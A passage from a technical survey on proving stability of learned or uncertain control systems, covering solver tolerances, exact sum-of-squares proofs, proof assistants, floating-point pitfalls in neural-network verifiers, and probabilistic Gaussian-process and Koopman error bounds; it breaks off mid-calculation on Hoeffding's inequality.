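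The stability claim in *Hyperlyve* needs three qualifications. First, the program excludes a cube around the origin where every coordinate is at most 10⁻⁶ in absolute value. The cube is much smaller than the region other tools exclude, but proving asymptotic stability still requires a local argument, such as one based on the linearization.

Second, the program certifies that V decreases throughout a given domain, but that domain need not be a region of attraction. For the polynomial system, dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and the domain is the square from −10 to 10 in each variable. At the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the trajectory leaves the square immediately. The certified region of attraction is a sublevel set of V inside the square, and its size is the one to compare with the sizes of the regions that other tools certify.

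The third qualification is that the published proof requires V to decrease only in the interior of each region, not on the faces between regions. The proof relies on the claim that a trajectory with constant V would have to follow the edges of a polyhedron, which a smooth f prevents because it does not allow sharp turns. In three or more dimensions, however, a trajectory can circle forever within a single flat face of a level surface. Requiring g·f to be negative on the faces between regions as well rules this out. This gap in the proof should not affect the benchmark results, because the program's upper bounds also cover those faces.

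### Smooth networks and Taylor bounds

When V is a smooth network, its gradient varies with the state, so the verifier has to bound V and f together. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* splits this task into checks on small cubes. Its loss function counts how many points of a 50 × 50 grid lie in a sublevel set where V decreases at every grid point, so training directly enlarges the estimated region of attraction. dReal then checks a cube around each of these points. If it finds a counterexample, the method discards that point and every point where V is higher.

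An explicit formula in the network's weights and the derivatives of f gives the radius of the ball in which the quadratic term in V guarantees decrease. The experiments exclude a ball of radius 10⁻⁴ from the dReal check, so the proof is complete if the formula gives at least this radius. On a Van der Pol oscillator and a second planar system, the verified region was larger than the region from a quadratic V. The counterexamples lay at the edge of the estimated region, where a cube can extend beyond the sublevel set. The union of the remaining cubes need not be invariant, so the safe region is the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the union.

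Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, limit the Lipschitz constant of V through the design of its layers. The weights then also give explicit bounds on its second and third derivatives. To prove that a function Φ is nonnegative on a box with centre c and half-widths v, they can use either of two lower bounds:

Φ(c) − K‖v‖, or Φ(c) − |∇Φ(c)|·v − ½H‖v‖²,

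where K is a Lipschitz constant of Φ, H bounds its second derivatives, and |∇Φ(c)| contains the absolute values of the partial derivatives. A third bound uses third derivatives. The program takes the best bound for each box and divides the box if the result is negative.

The worst-case number of boxes grows like (1/δ)ⁿ with only the Lipschitz bound, where δ is the required accuracy and n is the number of states. Using second derivatives reduces this growth to (1/δ)^(n/2), the same advantage that certified linear models have over sampling.

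For an inverted pendulum and a V with four layers, the decrease check took 0.62 seconds on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN took 8.75 seconds, and dReal had not finished after an hour. α,β-CROWN failed with a numerical error in this check on most of the other systems, so its speed can't be compared there. The method is still slow in higher dimensions, where the check took 8.4 minutes for a drone with six states and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight.

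Wei and colleagues check an inequality that also allows for a disturbance with a known bound ε(x), which appears in the same way as in the perturbation inequality. If f is only a model, its certified error can be treated as the disturbance. The check excludes a ball around the origin, so the result is practical stability. For the pendulum, the ball had a radius of 0.3, and the verified invariant set covered 72–75% of the state space, compared with 23% for a linear-quadratic regulator.

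The program can also report success once its upper and lower bounds on the minimum of Φ are within δ of each other, even if the lower bound is slightly negative. This proves only that Φ ≥ −δ. In the decrease check, Φ is the amount by which V decreases faster than a chosen rate ω(x), so V is certain to decrease only where ω(x) > δ. In the positivity check, Φ is V itself, and V ≥ −δ does not prove that V is positive. Requiring V to exceed δ outside the excluded ball would fix this.

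## Rounding errors and solver tolerances inside the proof

Near the equilibrium, the Lie derivative is so close to zero that a solver with tolerance δ can report false counterexamples. For the damped oscillator with V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂², the Lie derivative is −‖x‖², so the solver may report a counterexample anywhere within √δ of the origin, although V is a valid Lyapunov function. With δ = 0.0001, this radius is 0.01. Reducing δ shrinks the ball, but no positive δ removes it.

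### δ-complete decisions

Gao and colleagues call a solver *δ-complete* if it always correctly returns either "unsat", meaning that the formula for a counterexample has no solution, or "δ-sat", meaning that the formula's *δ-weakening* has one. The δ-weakening relaxes every comparison by δ, so g(x) ≥ 0 becomes g(x) ≥ −δ, and g(x) = 0 becomes |g(x)| ≤ δ. If only the weakened formula has a solution, both answers are correct and the solver may return either.

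This overlap makes the problem solvable. Suppose we want to know whether g(x) = 0 somewhere in a box. We choose a grid so fine that g changes by less than δ/4 between any state and its nearest grid point, and compute g at each grid point with an error below δ/8. If some computed value is at most δ/2 in absolute value, then |g| is below δ there, and "δ-sat" is correct. Otherwise |g| exceeds 3δ/8 at every grid point and therefore δ/8 everywhere, so "unsat" is correct. The argument is similar to the one for samples and a Lipschitz constant, except that the grid spacing comes from the formula for g. On bounded domains, the problem is NP-complete for formulas with exponentials and trigonometric functions. Practical solvers avoid the full grid by bounding g on whole boxes and discarding those that cannot contain a solution.

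An "unsat" result proves the original condition exactly, whatever the size of δ, but a "δ-sat" result may be a false alarm. In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a Lyapunov function or a safety certificate, and each condition goes to either an SMT solver or Lean, a *proof assistant* that checks every step of a formal proof. The 81 certificates that the system verified involve 296 conditions. The solver returned "δ-sat" for eight of these conditions, but these were false alarms, since Lean then proved all eight exactly as stated.

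The opposite mistake is to accept a certificate that holds only up to the tolerance. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier tools, which together verified 19 of 51 systems under their own conditions. Some of those conditions allow a tolerance or leave out a neighbourhood of the origin. Under exact conditions, 11 of the 19 certificates passed and four sum-of-squares certificates failed. The other four ended in "δ-sat", so they are unproved but may still be correct.

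### The rule with two nested balls

A modified Lyapunov rule avoids the origin altogether. The literature calls a function that satisfies it an *ε-Lyapunov function*, where ε is the radius of a ball. We write r for this radius, because ε already stands for the error bound. Let D be a domain that contains the ball of radius r, including its boundary. The rule requires a smaller radius r′ < r and numbers 0 < β < α and γ > 0 such that:

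- V(x) ≥ α at every state of D at a distance of r or more from the origin.
- V(x) ≤ β at every state within r′ of the origin.
- ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −γ at every state of D at a distance of r′ or more.

Trajectories that start in the inner ball then never leave the outer one. Suppose one did, and let t₂ be the first time it reaches distance r. Let t₁ be the last time before t₂ at which its distance was r′. V is at most β at t₁ and at least α at t₂, so V rises between these times. But the trajectory is outside the inner ball during that interval, so V must fall, which is a contradiction. The trajectory also cannot stay between the two spheres forever, because V would keep falling at a rate of at least γ, but V is bounded there. The trajectory therefore keeps returning to the inner ball.

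With this rule, we learn nothing about convergence inside the outer ball. A trajectory may keep leaving the inner ball and returning forever, so the result is a form of practical stability. On a closed, bounded domain, any V that satisfies Lyapunov's strict conditions also satisfies this rule for every r. To show this, we take α as the minimum of V outside the outer ball, choose r′ small enough that V stays below α in the inner ball, and take γ as the smallest margin outside the inner ball.

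For the oscillator, α = 0.691r², β = 1.809r′² and γ = r′², so the rule holds whenever r > 1.618r′. With r′ = 0.01 and r = 0.017, the margin outside the inner ball is at least 0.0001. Requiring the solver to prove only γ = 0.00005 leaves half of that margin for numerical error.

The soundness theorem guarantees that V satisfies the rule exactly if a δ-complete solver confirms it. The relative completeness theorem guarantees that if V satisfies the rule for a given r, every δ-complete solver with a small enough tolerance δ > 0 will confirm it. The ordinary Lyapunov conditions have no such completeness guarantee, because their margin vanishes at the origin.

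The completeness theorem gives no method for computing δ. After a "δ-sat" answer, an engineer can lower δ and try again, but repeated "δ-sat" answers don't show whether V is wrong or δ is still too large. Evaluating the Lie derivative with rigorous bounds at the state the solver returns can show that V is wrong, if the result is positive.

In published tests, dReal proved the rule for three systems:

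- a stable form of the Van der Pol oscillator, with a polynomial V of degree 6 and r = 10⁻¹²;
- a pendulum, with δ = 10⁻⁵⁰;
- a model of a jet engine, with δ = 10⁻²⁰.

For a fourth system, a four-state model of an engine's fuel control, dReal proved only a *barrier*, which shows that the state stays within a region but not that it approaches the equilibrium. The barrier proof also needs room for numerical error, so it requires inward motion on a surface slightly inside the one that trajectories must not cross.

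### Using the same margin for model error

Only the third condition contains the dynamics. If the solver has proved it for a surrogate f̂, and M is the largest value of ‖∇V‖ on D, the perturbation inequality gives

∇V·f ≤ −γ + Mε

outside the inner ball. If Mε < γ, V satisfies the rule for the true system as well, with γ − Mε in place of γ. One proof then covers both the solver's tolerance and the model error.

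A very small ball, however, allows almost no model error. Near the origin, the margin of a typical V shrinks with the square of the distance. For the Van der Pol certificate with r = 10⁻¹², γ can therefore be at most about 10⁻²⁴, up to a constant that depends on V. No fitted surrogate is that accurate. A ball this small is meaningful when the equations are exact, but for a learned model we have to choose one large enough for the model's error.

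For the oscillator on the unit disc with ε = 0.05, M is 3.618, so γ must exceed 0.181. Since γ = r′², this requires r′ > 0.425 and r > 0.688. We can do much better by giving the solver the gradient at each state instead of its maximum:

∇V(x)·f̂(x) + ‖∇V(x)‖ε ≤ −γ.

This condition can hold for any r′ above 0.181, so r can be as small as 0.293, the ultimate bound found earlier.

### The complexity of deciding stability directly

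A solver could in principle work directly on the definition of stability, without a Lyapunov function V. *Revisiting the Complexity of Stability of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (Gao, Kong and Clarke, 2018) studies this approach. A solver for its *δ-stability problem* must answer either that the system is stable or that it is unstable under some numerical perturbation of at most δ.

The difficulty depends on how often "for all" and "there exists" alternate in the formula. Stability means that for every radius there is a smaller radius such that all trajectories from the smaller ball stay in the larger one. These three alternating quantifiers put the problem in the third level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. Asymptotic stability is in the fourth level. Both results also depend on how hard it is to compute the functions in the formula,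 including the trajectories, and they require bounds on the states and on time. Without these bounds, both problems are undecidable even with the tolerance δ.

Lyapunov's method lowers the complexity by reducing the problem to whether some choice of coefficients for V makes the inequalities hold at all states. This formulation has two alternating quantifiers, "some" and "all", and does not involve trajectories. If someone supplies V, the only remaining task is to search for a state that violates an inequality. These complexity bounds are upper limits for the worst case and do not predict the running time on a particular system.

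### From approximate to exact sums of squares

Sum-of-squares programs have a different numerical problem. The solver works in floating-point arithmetic, so its matrix Q satisfies p(x) = z(x)ᵀQz(x) only approximately. The squares then add up to a polynomial close to p, which does not prove that p itself is nonnegative.

Devadze, Magron and Streif (2020), in *Computer-Assisted Proofs for Lyapunov Stability via Sums of Squares Certificates*, turn such results into exact proofs. They first fix a V with rational coefficients, then prove that V and −∇V·f are nonnegative by applying the following procedure to each:

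1. Subtract a small multiple of every squared monomial from the polynomial.
2. Ask the solver for an approximate sum of squares for what is left, and round its coefficients to rational numbers.
3. Compute the remaining discrepancy exactly, and add back the terms subtracted in step 1.
4. Write the result of step 3 as a sum of squares. If this fails, repeat with higher precision.

The oscillator's V = 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² shows how this works. Subtracting 0.1x₁² + 0.1x₂² leaves a polynomial that is approximately (1.18x₁ + 0.42x₂)² + (0.85x₂)². We can round these coefficients as roughly as 1.2, 0.4 and 0.8. The exact difference between V and the rounded squares is 0.06x₁² + 0.04x₁x₂ + 0.2x₂², which is itself a sum of squares, so

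V = (1.2x₁ + 0.4x₂)² + 0.64x₂² + 0.02(x₁ + x₂)² + 0.04x₁² + 0.18x₂².

Anyone can check this identity by multiplying out the brackets. Devadze and colleagues check it with the proof assistant Minlog, so they do not have to trust the solver that found the squares.

The procedure always ends if the polynomial has a matrix Q whose eigenvalues are all positive. It has no margin for rounding errors if the polynomial is zero at some state other than the origin. For the pendulum's energy, −∇V·f is bω², which is zero whenever the bob is at rest, so subtracting any positive multiple of θ² makes it negative at rest at every nonzero angle. The energy therefore leaves no margin for rounding errors, for the same reason that it leaves none for model errors.

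### Proof assistants

A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a theorem only if a small program, the *kernel*, has checked the complete proof. The proof can come from any source, including a language model, because an incorrect proof will not pass.

A stability proof must show that V satisfies the inequalities and that the inequalities imply stability. Doll and Shames (2026) formalize the second step in *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean*. Their theorem covers stability of points and of sets, in continuous and discrete time. Its proof uses only the sublevel sets of V and does not require the motion to be continuous, so the theorem also applies to systems whose state jumps. Earlier projects had formalized LaSalle's principle in the proof assistant Rocq and a theorem about feedback loops in Isabelle.

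Doll and Shames warn that the kernel checks theorems but not definitions. If someone formalizes "stable" incorrectly, or enters the wrong equations for the pendulum, Lean can accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. The kernel also has no information about the difference between f and a physical machine.

Lean can be slow at proving the inequalities. Cao and colleagues compared Lean with SMT solvers on the 81 certificates, allowing 900 seconds for each condition. Of the 41 certificates for polynomial systems, the SMT solvers alone verified all 41 and Lean alone verified 30. Of the 40 certificates for other systems, the SMT solvers verified 18 and Lean verified 34. The full system, which uses both, verified all 81. On the polynomial systems that each approach verified, the mean time was 1.65 seconds for the SMT solvers and 512 seconds for Lean.

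One of their examples shows why a formal proof can succeed where a numerical search does not. The condition to be proved contains a cosine and places no limits on the coordinates. dReal requires such limits, and the one solver that could accept the condition ran out of time. But the condition concerns only states on the unit circle, and Lean's proof uses simple facts such as 1 + cos x₁ ≥ 0 and |x₁x₂| ≤ ½ to show that the relevant derivative is at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

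A proof assistant can also check the output of a numerical verifier. *TorchLean* (2026) divides a region away from the equilibrium into boxes and takes a lower bound for V and an upper bound for its Lie derivative on each box. Lean checks that these bounds have the right signs and that the boxes cover the region. The stability conclusion holds if the bounds are correct, which needs a separate proof.

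### Completeness in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for stating that a property holds along every solution of a differential equation. In *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, Tan and Platzer (2020) use it to state the definition of stability and derive Lyapunov's rules from its axioms, so an engineer who picks the wrong inequalities for a special kind of stability cannot complete the proof. The remaining polynomial inequalities can be decided exactly, without a tolerance, although this can take a very long time. Tan and Platzer carried out several proofs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic. As Doll and Shames point out, KeYmaera X relies on external programs such as Mathematica, so a user has to trust those too.

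*Differential Equation Inductive Robustness Axiomatization* (Platzer and Qian, 2026) proves that the logic is complete for a class of robust safety properties. The dynamics must be polynomial, the sets bounded and defined by polynomial inequalities, and the time horizon finite. A system is *robustly safe* if all its initial states are safe and every trajectory that starts in the initial set or on its boundary is in the interior of the safe set at all later times up to the horizon. If a system is robustly safe, the logic contains a proof, and an algorithm can find it.

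The definition allows trajectories to start on the boundary of the safe set. This matters for sublevel sets, where the initial set and the safe set are the same. If V decreases strictly on the boundary of {V ≤ c}, the set is robustly safe over any finite horizon, and applying the result again from the end of each interval proves that trajectories never leave. A purely numerical method cannot handle the start of a trajectory on the boundary, because the distance to the unsafe states is zero there. Platzer and Qian use exact Taylor polynomials for a short initial period and numerical approximations with proven error bounds after that.

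Their result also involves model error. A system that remains safe when its velocity is off by some constant ε > 0 is robustly safe, but some robustly safe systems cannot tolerate any constant error. Consider dx/dt = v, dv/dt = 1, starting from x = v = 0, with the requirement x ≥ 0. Any constant error can push x below zero at the start, when v is still zero. An error of at most t/4 at time t is harmless, so the system is robustly safe.

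Platzer and Qian also describe an algorithm whose tolerance is a required distance δ(t) from the unsafe states. It either proves robust safety or correctly reports that some trajectory comes closer than δ(t). All of these results concern safety over a finite time, and none proves convergence to an equilibrium.

### Floating-point errors in neural-network verifiers

Rounding can invalidate a proof about a neural network in two places: in the verifier's own calculations and in the network when it runs. The standard remedy for the first is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The derivative bound in the Taylor truncation theorem came from a numerical maximization, so it would need an enclosure computed this way to be rigorous. Verifiers that neglect rounding can give wrong answers. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard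 (2020) found inputs that contradict a verifier's claims about a trained network. They also constructed networks for which a second verifier gives wrong results.

Exact calculations in the verifier do not protect against rounding in the running network. Take the unstable system dx/dt = x + u with a controller that has one ReLU neuron:

u = 10⁶ − max(0, 10⁶ + 2x).

In exact arithmetic, u = −2x near the origin, so dx/dt = −x and the origin is exponentially stable. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart. For |x| < 0.0156, the sum 10⁶ + 2x rounds to 10⁶, the controller outputs zero, and the state moves away from the origin. We can treat the rounding as a controller error of at most ε_u = 0.03125. With V = x², the perturbation inequality then proves that V decreases for |x| > 0.03125, which gives practical stability.

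Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, used the same kind of cancellation to make a verifier for image classifiers issue false certificates. The verifier, which is itself formally verified and calculates in exact arithmetic, certifies that no change to an image within a given distance alters the network's answer. Murray added a bias of one million to each neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the next layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, Murray found an image within the certified distance that the network classified differently when run in floating point. On two other data sets, 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates were false. These figures are lower bounds because the search could have missed some false certificates.

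The same search found no false certificates for the original networks at the usual distances. Murray found counterexamples only for changes of about 0.000002 or less. Rounding in an ordinary controller is probably also small compared with the margin far from the equilibrium, but a proof in exact arithmetic does not show that this holds for a particular network.

The order of the additions matters too. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, evaluated from left to right, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 but 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may change the order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. An error bound for a controller therefore has to cover every order of operations that its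 hardware might use.

Verifying the program code instead of the mathematical network would in principle account for all of these effects, but current tools struggle to do it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight software verifiers on 912 tasks, with different models of the mathematical library functions. PeSCo wrongly declared between 10 and 27 properties true, depending on the library model. In a stability proof, this kind of error would certify a bad V. CBMC wrongly declared up to 121 properties false, which would mean rejecting a good V. Every verifier left most of the tasks undecided, except CBMC when it ran without a library model.

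Murray's remedy keeps the exact-arithmetic analysis and adds a bound on how far the running network can deviate from exact arithmetic. The bound covers every input within the certified distance, and the method first checks that no number can overflow. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that applies it is a separate, unverified implementation. That program rejected every certificate that the search had shown to be false. For a controller, such a bound over the whole domain could serve directly as ε_u in the stability proof.

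## Error bounds that hold with high probability

The error bounds so far come from equations or from measurements without noise. Real measurements contain noise, and an unlucky set of them can make a model look more accurate than it is. A bound computed from noisy data therefore holds only with some probability, and two statements about that probability are easy to confuse:

- With 99% probability, the error is at most ε at every state in the domain.
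- The error is at most ε at 99% of the states in the domain.

The first statement is a *uniform* claim. Its probability refers to the data, so if engineers repeated the whole experiment many times, at most about 1% of the resulting bounds would fail at one or more states. Whenever the bound holds, it holds at every state, so we can put ε into the perturbation inequality. The stability conclusion then also holds with probability at least 99%.

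The second statement is a *coverage* claim. It permits large errors at 1% of the states in every experiment, and a trajectory may have to cross those states. In the earlier spike example, the surrogate −x is exact on 99.9% of the interval from −1 to 1, but every trajectory that starts to the right of the spike gets stuck at the spike. These starting states make up a quarter of the interval.

If the error is at most ε on 99% of the domain and has Lipschitz constant K, a weaker bound holds on the whole domain. On a square with sides of length 2, the remaining 1% has an area of 0.04. This is too small to contain every state within 0.23 of a given state, even one in a corner. Every state is therefore within 0.23 of a state where the error is at most ε, so the error is at most ε + 0.23K everywhere. On a ten-dimensional cube with the same side length, the corresponding distance is more than the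 width of the cube.

An ordinary 99% confidence interval guarantees only that the error bound holds with 99% probability at any one state chosen in advance. The bound may fail at different states for different data sets, so the probability that it holds at all states at once can be much lower. For 100 states with independent errors, the probability that all the intervals hold is only 37%.

### Gaussian-process error bounds

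A Gaussian process predicts an unknown function from samples and attaches a standard deviation to each prediction. The user chooses a *kernel* k(x, y), which specifies how closely the values at x and y are related, for example e^(−|x − y|). Let g be one component of the model error f − f̂, measured at states x₁, …, x_n with noise of standard deviation R. Let y be the list of measurements, K the matrix of all k(xᵢ, xⱼ), and k(x) the list of all k(x, xᵢ). The prediction m and its standard deviation σ are

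m(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + R²I)⁻¹y,
σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + R²I)⁻¹k(x).

Adding m to f̂ gives a corrected surrogate, and the remaining error is g − m.

To bound this error, we need to limit how irregular g can be. Each kernel has a *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), a set of functions with its own norm. For the kernel e^(−|x − y|) and a function that is zero at the ends of the interval, the norm is given by

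‖g‖² = ½∫(g(x)² + g′(x)²) dx.

Steep functions have large norms. The spike, which is 0.6 high and 0.002 wide, has a norm of about 19.

Without noise, the error is at most the norm times the standard deviation:

|g(x) − m(x)| ≤ ‖g‖σ(x).

This bound again follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In an RKHS, the value g(x) is the inner product of g with the function k(·, x). The prediction is a weighted sum of sampled values, so the error is the inner product of g with k(·, x) − Σwᵢk(·, xᵢ), whose norm is σ(x).

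With noise, the multiplier has to be larger. Suppose that ‖g‖ ≤ B and that the noise is independent and *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|g(x) − m(x)| ≤ βσ(x) at every x, with β = B + √(ln det(I + K/R²) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

The bound is uniform in x because the noise enters the proof through a single random quantity that does not depend on x. If that quantity is small, the bound holds for all x simultaneously.

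For example, suppose there are 100 measurements at one state, with R = 0.1, B = 2, δ = 0.01 and k(x, x) = 1. At that state σ is 0.01 and β is 6.3, so the error is at most 0.063. An ordinary 99% interval for a single state would be ±0.026.

For a system with several components, we divide δ among them and use the componentwise form of the perturbation inequality. With f̂ now denoting the corrected surrogate, the condition is

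∇V(x)·f̂(x) + Σ|∂V/∂xᵢ|βᵢσᵢ(x) < 0.

The error term is small near the data and large far from them, so new measurements can enlarge the region where the condition holds.

### Growing a certified region from data

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) uses this effect to learn a region of attraction through experiments on the real system, without leaving the true region, with high probability. Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, also improve the controller along the way. The method works in discrete time and starts from a controller that is safe on a small initial set:

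1. At each point of a grid, compute an upper confidence bound on V(f(x)) − V(x). One such bound is V(f̂(x)) − V(x) + L_Vβσ(x), where L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V.
2. Find the largest sublevel set in which this bound is below −Lτ at every grid point outside the initial set. Here τ is the grid's covering radius and L is a Lipschitz constant of V(f(x)) − V(x), so the decrease also holds between grid points.
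3. Take a measurement inside the sublevel set, where the model is uncertain but the next state is certain to stay in the set.
4. Update the Gaussian process and return to step 1.

If the noise is sub-Gaussian and the norm of the model error is below the assumed bound, then with high probability every sublevel set found this way lies in the true region of attraction and the experiments never leave that region. The method chooses each new state using earlier noisy results, which would invalidate many statistical bounds, but the bound with β holds for samples chosen this way and after every measurement.

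More data cannot enlarge the certified region beyond the largest suitable sublevel set of V. If V is quadratic, that set may fit the true region poorly. Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018), in *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, replace the quadratic function with V(x) = ‖φ(x)‖², where φ is a network designed to be zero only at the origin. They train the network to separate safe from unsafe states, and demonstrate the method on a simulated pendulum.

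The same reasoning works for other objects that change over time. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, consider the probability distribution of a random system's state, described by a list of parameters ω with target ω*. From transition data, they estimate how fast a Lyapunov function W decreases, and prove

W(ω+) − W(ω) ≤ −s(‖ω − ω*‖) + Δ,

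where s is increasing and Δ collects the high-probability error bounds. As with a constant ε, a constant Δ guarantees decrease only outside a residual set around the target. The paper evaluates its certificates on a linear example and does not establish them for the policies it trains on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

### Finite-data bounds for Koopman models

The functions used earlier to construct V are eigenfunctions of the *Koopman operator*, which maps a function φ of the state to φ(f(x)), the value of φ one step later. The operator is linear even if f is not. *Extended dynamic mode decomposition* (EDMD) approximates the operator from data. An engineer chooses N functions of the state, z(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_N(x)), usually including the state variables. Least squares then gives a matrix A for which z(f(x)) ≈ Az(x) at the samples.

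This model has two sources of error. The first is the *estimation error*, which arises because finite data give A instead of the best matrix A*. It satisfies

‖(A − A*)z(x)‖ ≤ ‖A − A*‖‖z(x)‖.

Only the matrix A is random, so a probabilistic bound on ‖A − A*‖ gives a bound on the model error that holds for all x simultaneously, with the same probability. If every φᵢ is Lipschitz and zero at the origin, this error bound is also proportional to ‖x‖, which is what asymptotic stability requires.

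*Koopman operator theory* (Mezić, Cortés and colleagues, 2026) reports that reaching accuracy ε with probability 1 − δ requires on the order of N²/(δε²) independent samples. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% therefore multiplies the number of samples by 50. In the Gaussian-process bound, δ appears only inside a logarithm.

The second source is the *projection error*, which remains even with unlimited data unless the chosen functions are *invariant*, meaning that each φᵢ(f(x)) is exactly a linear combination of those functions. For general functions, Mezić and colleagues describe bounds on the mean squared projection error over the domain. These bounds support only a coverage claim, because a root-mean-square error of 0.01, for instance, permits an error of 0.1 at 1% of the states.

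According to *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025), bounds for data from one long trajectory need further assumptions about the operator. The paper also describes a result for noisy data that proves convergence but not a rate, so the result gives no error bound for a finite data set.

### From a Koopman bound to a stabilizing controller

Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2024), in *SafEDMD*, turn the estimation bound into a controller design. Their model contains terms in z, terms in the input u and products of the two. They fix some of its entries so that it is exact at the origin. With probability 1 − δ, the remaining error r satisfies

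‖r‖ ≤ c_x‖z(x)‖ + c_u‖u‖

at every state and input in the domain. With d samples and a sampling period Δt, the estimation part of c_x and c_u is of order 1/√(δd) + Δt². The term Δt² comes from approximating the effect of the input over one period, so more data do not reduce it. The theorem assumes independent, noise-free samples, and a proportional bound on the projection error has to come from elsewhere.

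The design requires a controller and a function V = z(x)ᵀP⁻¹z(x) that decreases under that controller for every error r within the bound. A semidefinite program can search for both, although the computation grows like N⁶. If it finds them and there are enough data, then with probability 1 − δ every trajectory that starts where V ≤ 1 converges exponentially to the origin. For a smooth enough system, this guarantee also covers the motion between sampling times.

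Without an input, the stability condition reduces to the discrete-time one given earlier, c_x < (1 − ρ)√(λmin/λmax), where ρ is the contraction factor per step. For a sampling period of 0.01 seconds and a contraction rate of 1 per second, 1 − ρ is about 0.01. If the unknown factor multiplying 1/√(δd) were 1, reaching c_x = 0.01 with δ = 0.05 would take more than 200,000 samples.

Strässer and colleagues use far fewer samples in their examples. For an inverted pendulum, they take 6,000 samples with a period of 0.01 seconds. They use z = (θ, ω, sin θ) and set δ = 0.05 and c_x = c_u = 0.0003. Learning the model and designing the controller took less than a second. In simulation, the controller stabilized the pendulum, while a linear-quadratic regulator based on an ordinary linear Koopman model did not.

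However, the example does not verify the theorem's assumptions. The data contain noise of up to 0.01, which the theorem does not cover, although *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (2024) reports that the method can handle noise. The paper states the constants without deriving them, and a calculation that is not in the paper shows that they cannot hold on the whole sampled domain. At an angular velocity of 5, sin θ changes in one step by about +0.05 at θ = 0, −0.05 at θ = π and +0.05 at θ = 2π. Any linear combination of θ, ω and sin θ must be off by at least 0.05 at one of these states, but the bound is at most 0.0024. The bound may hold near the equilibrium, where cos θ hardly changes, and the controller needs it only in the region where V ≤ 1.

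The second example has invariant functions, so it has no projection error. It uses 100 samples and c_x = c_u = 0.005. Mezić and colleagues note that invariant functions need only a limited number of samples, so the small data set is more plausible here.

### Predictive control with a learned model

A kernel can also provide the functions for EDMD, with one function k(·, xᵢ) for each data point. The resulting bounds hold at every state, which avoids the problem with mean squared errors, and they are deterministic if the data are noise-free and the dynamics are smooth enough. In *Data-driven Model Predictive Control*, the constant error bound is of order h^(q + ½), where h is the covering radius and q ≥ 1 is the smoothness degree of the kernel. The constants in the proportional bound are of order h^(q − ½). For q = 1, halving h reduces the constant bound by a factor of about 2.8 but the proportional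 bound by a factor of only about 1.4.

These orders assume that the data determine exactly how the input acts at each chosen point. In practice, the method uses a cluster of at least m + 1 measurements with different input values near each point, where m is the number of inputs. This adds an error proportional to the cluster's radius, with a factor that grows as the chosen points get closer together. An engineer therefore has to choose the points first and then make the clusters small enough.

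In the stability proof for MPC, the Lyapunov function is again the optimal cost, written V_H for a horizon of H steps. Suppose that for every horizon j up to H, the cost V_j(x) is at most B_j times the smallest possible cost of one step from x. For the learned model, V_H then decreases at each step by at least α times the cost of that step, with

α = 1 − (B_H − 1)Π(B_j − 1) / (ΠB_j − Π(B_j − 1)),

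where the products run from j = 2 to H. If every B_j is 3, then α is negative for H = 3, 0.16 for H = 4 and 0.95 for H = 10. On the true system, a proportional model error can cancel part of this decrease. Small enough constants leave some of it at every state, and the equilibrium remains asymptotically stable.

*Exponential stability of data-driven nonlinear MPC based on input/output models* (Bold, Schimperna and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to systems where only some variables can be measured. The controller uses recent inputs and outputs in place of the full state. Because the cost no longer includes every state variable, V_H alone may rise, so the proof adds a weighted sum of squares of these recent values. A proportional error bound with small enough constants then gives exponential stability. The proof multiplies the model error by 1 + L + … + L^H, where L is the model's Lipschitz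 constant. For H = 20, this sum is 21 if L = 1 and 225 if L = 1.2, so a longer horizon can require a much more accurate model.

Their example controls the level in one of two connected tanks, using a horizon of 20 steps and models built from 100, 500 or 2,500 data points. In the simulations, V_H alone did not decrease steadily with any of the three models. The extended function decreased steadily with 500 and 2,500 points but not with 100. Convergence was faster with more data, though slower than with the exact equations.

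The theory predicts a much smaller benefit. The model has four input variables, so using 25 times as many points reduces the covering radius h by a factor of about 2.2. For the kernel in the example, the guaranteed constant is proportional to √h, so it falls by a factor of only 1.5. The theorem also contains unknown constants, so the data sizes are only illustrative and do not certify the controller.

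### Validating a controller on random samples

Random testing takes less computation than finding a network controller's exact worst-case error, and it treats the controller as a black box. *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (Hertneck et al., 2018) uses random testing to validate a learned approximation of a model predictive controller.

Suppose that an unknown proportion μ of cases passes a test, and that we observe a proportion μ̃ among p independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality gives

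P(|μ̃ − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2pt²).

For an error of t = 0.01 at 99% confidence, we need 2e^(−2pt²) ≤ 0.01, so

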